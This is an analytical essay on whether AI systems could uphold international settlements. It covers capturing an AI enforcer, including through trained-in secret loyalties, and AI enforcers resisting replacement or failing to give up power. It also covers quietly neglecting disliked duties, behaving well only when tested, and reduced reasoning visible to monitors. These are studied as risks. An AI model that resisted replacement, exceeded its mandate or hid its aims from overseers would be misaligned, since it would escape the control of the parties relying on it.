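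The argument that AI systems could uphold a settlement has three parts. First, an institution could preserve its founding instructions almost perfectly. Suppose a computer keeps five copies of every character in a settlement and compares them once a year. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given character, the majority will be wrong about that character in about one in a hundred million comparisons. Second, the institution has to apply the text to new cases. AI systems could do this, and the parties could keep the original versions of those systems to check whether later versions interpret the terms in the same way. Third, the institution has to withstand attack, which requires overwhelming force.

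Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers built such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They treat whether that would be good and how likely it is as separate questions.

Copying a settlement's text correctly is the easiest part of upholding it. Storage errors are mostly independent, so comparing more copies helps catch them. But additional copies will not reveal the error if all the AI systems misunderstand a clause in the same way.

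### What it is worth to capture the enforcer

A party could take control of an AI enforcer, even though it couldn't bribe one with land or a title. The party's engineers might train a secret loyalty into the system or add one in a later update. The party could also seize the data centers that run the system, or gain influence over the people who interpret the rules.

Suppose two parties each hold 5,000 units, and a party that captures the enforcer gets all 10,000. The enforcer punishes a failed attempt by taking 1,000 units, which leaves the offender with 4,000. An attempt therefore risks 1,000 units to gain 5,000, so a party that values each unit equally will try if its chance of success is above 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17%. A party that values the logarithm of its holdings will try if its chance is above about 24%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the penalty.

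| What a failed attempt leaves the party | Chance of success above which a party that values each unit equally will try | The same for a party that values the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4,900 units | 2% | 3% |
| 4,000 units | 17% | 24% |
| 2,500 units | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 44% | 70% |
| 1 unit | 50% | 92% |

As with retaliation, harsher penalties deter a cautious party much more than they deter a party that wants as much of the future as it can get. No penalty deters the second party once its chance of capturing the enforcer passes one-half, so the parties have to rely mostly on making capture difficult.

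Secret attempts are harder to deter because a party loses nothing if the enforcer never notices its failed attempt. With a penalty of 1,000 units, an attempt with a 2% chance of success is worth making for a party that values each unit equally if the enforcer would notice fewer than about one failure in ten.

Fear of the other side's plans makes this worse. Suppose a party believes its rival has a 20% chance of capturing the enforcer, which would leave the party with 1 unit. If the party values each unit equally, staying loyal is then worth about 4,000 units, the same as it would get if its own attempt at capture failed. If that attempt would also alert the enforcer and end the rival's chances, even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. A party that values the logarithm of its units would have even more reason to try, because it would value staying loyal the same as a guaranteed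 910 units.

Making the enforcer weaker than either party can reduce the prize for capturing it. Suppose each side has 100 units of military force and the enforcer has 40. If one side attacks the other, it faces 140. If it captures the enforcer instead, it has an advantage of 140 to 100, but victory isn't certain. If that gave it a 70% chance of winning everything and otherwise left it with 1 unit, capture would be worth about 7,000 units instead of 10,000. The threshold for a party that values each unit equally would then rise from 17% to 33%.

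A small enforcer can also do less harm if it turns against its makers. But once one side's force grows beyond 140, the enforcer and the victim together can no longer stop it. The enforcer would therefore have to grow with the strongest party, and Neyman would let it earn resources in the world economy to pay for its own improvement. The power this would give it alarmed some readers who replied, and one thought the plan came close to global authoritarianism.

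Dividing the enforcer makes it harder to misuse. Neyman suggests that one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision is within its mandate, and a third could act. If a party had an independent 20% chance of capturing each system, it would have less than a 1% chance of capturing all three. But a party that wants to attack its neighbor may only need to paralyze the enforcer, which it could do by capturing any one of the three. It would have about a 49% chance of capturing at least one.

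### Guards who became rulers

Past rulers often tried to secure their guards' loyalty by recruiting men with no local ties. Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought large numbers of boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea. His officers converted them to Islam and trained them as cavalry. These slave soldiers, called mamluks, had no relatives in Egypt who might draw them into its politics. The sultan died in 1249 while a French crusader army was invading. The next year his mamluks killed his son and heir, and mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

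The Ottomans had a similar corps, the Janissaries. The state originally took Christian boys from the Balkans for it, converted them, and did not allow them to marry. Over time Janissaries married, went into trade and enrolled their own sons, so they became an interest group like any other. In 1622 they overthrew Osman II, whom they suspected of planning to replace them. In 1807 they helped bring down Selim III, who had created a rival force on European lines. They never took the throne, but for two centuries a sultan who threatened their position risked his life. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826 by turning artillery on its barracks.

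These cases show that isolating the guards was not enough to keep them obedient, though many other armies have obeyed civilian governments for centuries. The mamluks had a strong common interest in keeping their position, and the Janissaries developed outside interests despite their isolation. An AI enforcer would have no children to promote, but it could still resist replacement, since almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it stays in charge.

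England had a more effective check after 1689, when the king could not keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent and Parliament usually passed the law governing military discipline for only a year at a time. The parties to a settlement could likewise require the enforcer to stop working unless all of them renewed its authority. But the party that had grown strongest would be the most likely to refuse, so the rule that prevents the enforcer from becoming a ruler would also let a would-be conqueror switch it off. Letting renewal fail only if several parties refuse would help, though not in a settlement between two.

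### The United States before 1861

Neyman cites the US Constitution as evidence that rivals can agree on a common enforcer. In 1787 the states disagreed over the slave trade and whether small states should have as many votes as large ones, but they compromised because they all wanted a union.

Several of those terms protected slavery. Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808. Three-fifths of the enslaved population counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives, although enslaved people could not vote. States had to return people who escaped. Each state had two senators, so slave states could block any law as long as they were as numerous as free states.

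The new federal government had few soldiers, but it had courts, territories and the power to admit new states, so the two sides competed for control of it. Slaveholders held the presidency for about 50 of its first 72 years. Congress tried to keep the numbers of slave and free states equal. Under a compromise of 1820, Maine joined that year as a free state and Missouri in 1821 as a slave state.

The contest grew worse in the 1850s, after California's admission gave the free states a majority in the Senate. An 1850 federal law required ordinary citizens in free states to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. In 1854 President Pierce sent troops to Boston to return one man, Anthony Burns, to Virginia. Many Northerners came to see the federal government as the slaveholders' police force. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not keep slavery out of the territories,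 which ruled out the main compromise available.

In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without an electoral vote from any slave state. He promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but by February 1861 seven states had voted to secede. Early in March Congress approved a constitutional amendment to guarantee the promise, and none of the seven came back. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, because slaveholders expected the free states to keep growing and did not believe that a promise made in 1861 would bind a stronger majority later. The war that followed killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers.

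Other causes mattered, above all the enormous wealth slaveholders had invested in human beings. But the episode shows how a common enforcer can turn a dispute between rivals into a struggle to control it. The federal government was important enough to fight over, but its army of only about 16,000 in 1860 was too weak to make secession look hopeless.

If an AI enforcer had fixed instructions, no party could gain lawful control of it by winning elections. But fixed instructions can also protect injustice, as the American case shows. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, and none of them had been a party to the settlement. With 15 slave states opposed, an amendment to abolish slavery would have needed 45 other states in favor, for a total of 60, and the country has only 50 even today. A perfectly loyal enforcer of those terms might have upheld slavery for as long as the slave states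 wanted it.

### Disputes about what the rules mean

One reader asked Neyman what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people there, or if a government massacred a minority that then tried to secede. Neyman would settle foreseeable disputes in advance, even if that meant an exception for Taiwan to get China to sign. For the rest, a panel could interpret the rules as courts do. The watchman could also simulate a chosen panel of people and follow the agreement they would reach, or work out a fair bargain weighted by each power's strength.

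The last suggestion would give the strongest power more as its lead grew, which is what the settlement is supposed to prevent. The simulated panel is more promising because the parties could try it on old disputes before relying on it, though they would still have to agree on its members.

Misreading an agreement does far more harm when the interpreter can use force. When Emperor Ferdinand II enforced his own reading of the Peace of Augsburg in 1629, he prolonged a war. An AI enforcer could guard against this by acting only when it was, say, 90% sure that a party had broken the terms. But a party could then take a series of steps that each looked 80% likely to be a breach without triggering enforcement. Clear, arbitrary lines, such as the 1624 date in the Peace of Westphalia, work better than a confidence threshold because they leave less to interpret.

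One reader raised a more basic objection, doubting that AI adds much. The reader argued that governments can already make strong commitments, for example by promising nuclear retaliation against anyone who breaks a rule, and could have found impartial judges if they had wanted them. In the reader's view, they have not done so because they don't know what they want to commit to. The reader allowed that impartial execution might be a gain, since an AI enforcer could refrain from using its surveillance for anything else.

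### What replaces war as the last resort

If an enforcer makes war impossible, the parties can no longer judge an offer by what they would get from fighting. They have to compare it with some other outcome, and one reader pointed out to Neyman that which outcome they use matters a great deal.

On Earth, the natural fallback is that everyone keeps what they have. This rewards whoever holds the most when the enforcer starts work, even if they took some of their land by force the year before. Unowned resources, such as those in space, have no such default. Dividing space by population would give the United States about 4% and China about 17%. Dividing it by economic output at market prices would raise the US share to about a quarter and leave China's about the same.

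The parties could leave space unclaimed until they agree. That favors those who are content to wait, and gives a veto to any community that wants space left alone. Whatever the fallback, a power will refuse to sign if it expects to be worse off under it than without an enforcer. The parties may therefore have to settle the hardest questions of distribution at the start, although Neyman hoped to leave them to wiser people later.

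Neyman's watchman would stop a genocide, but protecting a religious minority's schools from closure would probably fall outside its duties. If the watchman also prevented armed revolt, the minority would lose its last resort without a replacement. A settlement that bans rebellion would need to give such communities another protection, such as a right to leave with their property.

### Rivals who want each other to lose

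Fearon's case for peace assumes that war's destruction is a loss to both sides, but some parties may value a rival's loss for its own sake. In his example, two states divide $100, and war costs each $20 at even odds, so any split that gives each side between $30 and $70 is at least as good as war for both. If each side also counts every dollar the other holds as a loss of 50 cents to itself, the range shrinks to about $43 to $57. If each counts it as a full dollar lost, only an even split is as good as war, and neither side gains by choosing it. If each counts it as more than a dollar lost, both would rather fight, and they would have no reason to build an enforcer.

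Both states must be hostile to rule out a peaceful bargain. If one is hostile and the other cares only about its own holdings, a peaceful bargain always remains, though on worse terms for the second state. For example, a state that counts each dollar its rival holds as a dollar lost would demand at least $50, but its rival would still accept as little as $30.

Pure spite of this kind may be rare, but a party can also want its rival poorer because it thinks the rival will use resources to do wrong. To an abolitionist, a richer slaveholder meant more people enslaved. Compromise is easier if each side gives up the practices the other hates most, because each then has much less reason to want the other poorer. But some practices, such as slavery, are so central to one side's way of life that it will fight to keep them.

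### Whether the arrangement can ever end

Neyman wants the major powers to be able to change the watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. The rule should not name particular countries, since the United States and China may not be important in a hundred years. If each of five powers has an independent 30% chance of opposing a change, they will reach consensus only 17% of the time. At least four will support it 53% of the time, but a rule that lets four powers decide would also let them turn the watchman against the fifth.

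Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues, to the contrary, that such an arrangement could not last. (A singleton is a single agency that controls everything.) The article claims that people and states are unified only while they pursue a narrow goal against outside resistance, and that their internal divisions return once the resistance ends. The mamluks fit this description well, since their factions fought over the sultanate for much of its history.

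AI systems may differ from human forces, because many copies of one system can share the same goals as soldiers never do. But Palladium extends its argument to minds as well as states, and a system's duties can conflict. An enforcer that must prevent both war and dictatorship would have to choose if a dictator's fall were likely to start a war. If Palladium is right, the enforcer itself could later split into civil war, with much stronger weapons than the parties had at the start. The danger if Finnveden and colleagues are right is that a mistake in the founding terms becomes permanent.

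A partial remedy is to give the enforcer a fixed term and narrow duties at first. Neyman sees the watchman as a transition, after which countries might choose to form a world government. But the plan depends on the system giving up its power on schedule, and no party can be sure that a system strong enough to stop every army will do so.

### Whether AI systems apply rules they may dislike

An enforcer would sometimes have to protect people whose practices conflict with values it acquired in training. For example, a settlement might let each community run its own schools, and one might teach girls less than boys. One reader of Neyman's post argued that even a well-aligned watchman would have many values beyond keeping the peace, because training on a narrow behavior tends to change a model's character more broadly. On that view, no such system would be politically neutral.

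Evidence from current models is mixed on whether an AI enforcer would stay within its mandate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authority when it faces a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in almost half of the trials when run without product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found its own tests of GPT-6 Astra of limited use because the model so often recognized that it was being tested. An enforcer could likewise behave well during inspections and differently in a real crisis.

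The parties would also want to know whether an enforcer was secretly neglecting a duty it disliked. An open refusal would be fairly safe, since the parties could see it and change the terms. But an enforcer that quietly responded late to attacks on a community it disapproved of would leave that community effectively unprotected, and the community's rivals might notice before the community did. Developers look for hidden aims partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out less of it than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this kind of monitoring has "no good substitute now".

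An enforcer would also need to be far more capable than these models, so their good results may not carry over to it.

The philosopher Will MacAskill suggests a different protection in an interview with Wiblin. If developers trained AI systems to be as averse to risk as people are, a system with bad aims might accept a modest guaranteed payment instead of gambling on a takeover. An enforcer that valued the logarithm of its resources, like the cautious party in Forethought's example, would stay loyal for a guaranteed 100 units if a takeover had a 50% chance of success. But the parties would have built the enforcer to be stronger than they were. If its chance of success were 95%, keeping it loyal would take about 6,310 units, more than either party would receive under an even split.
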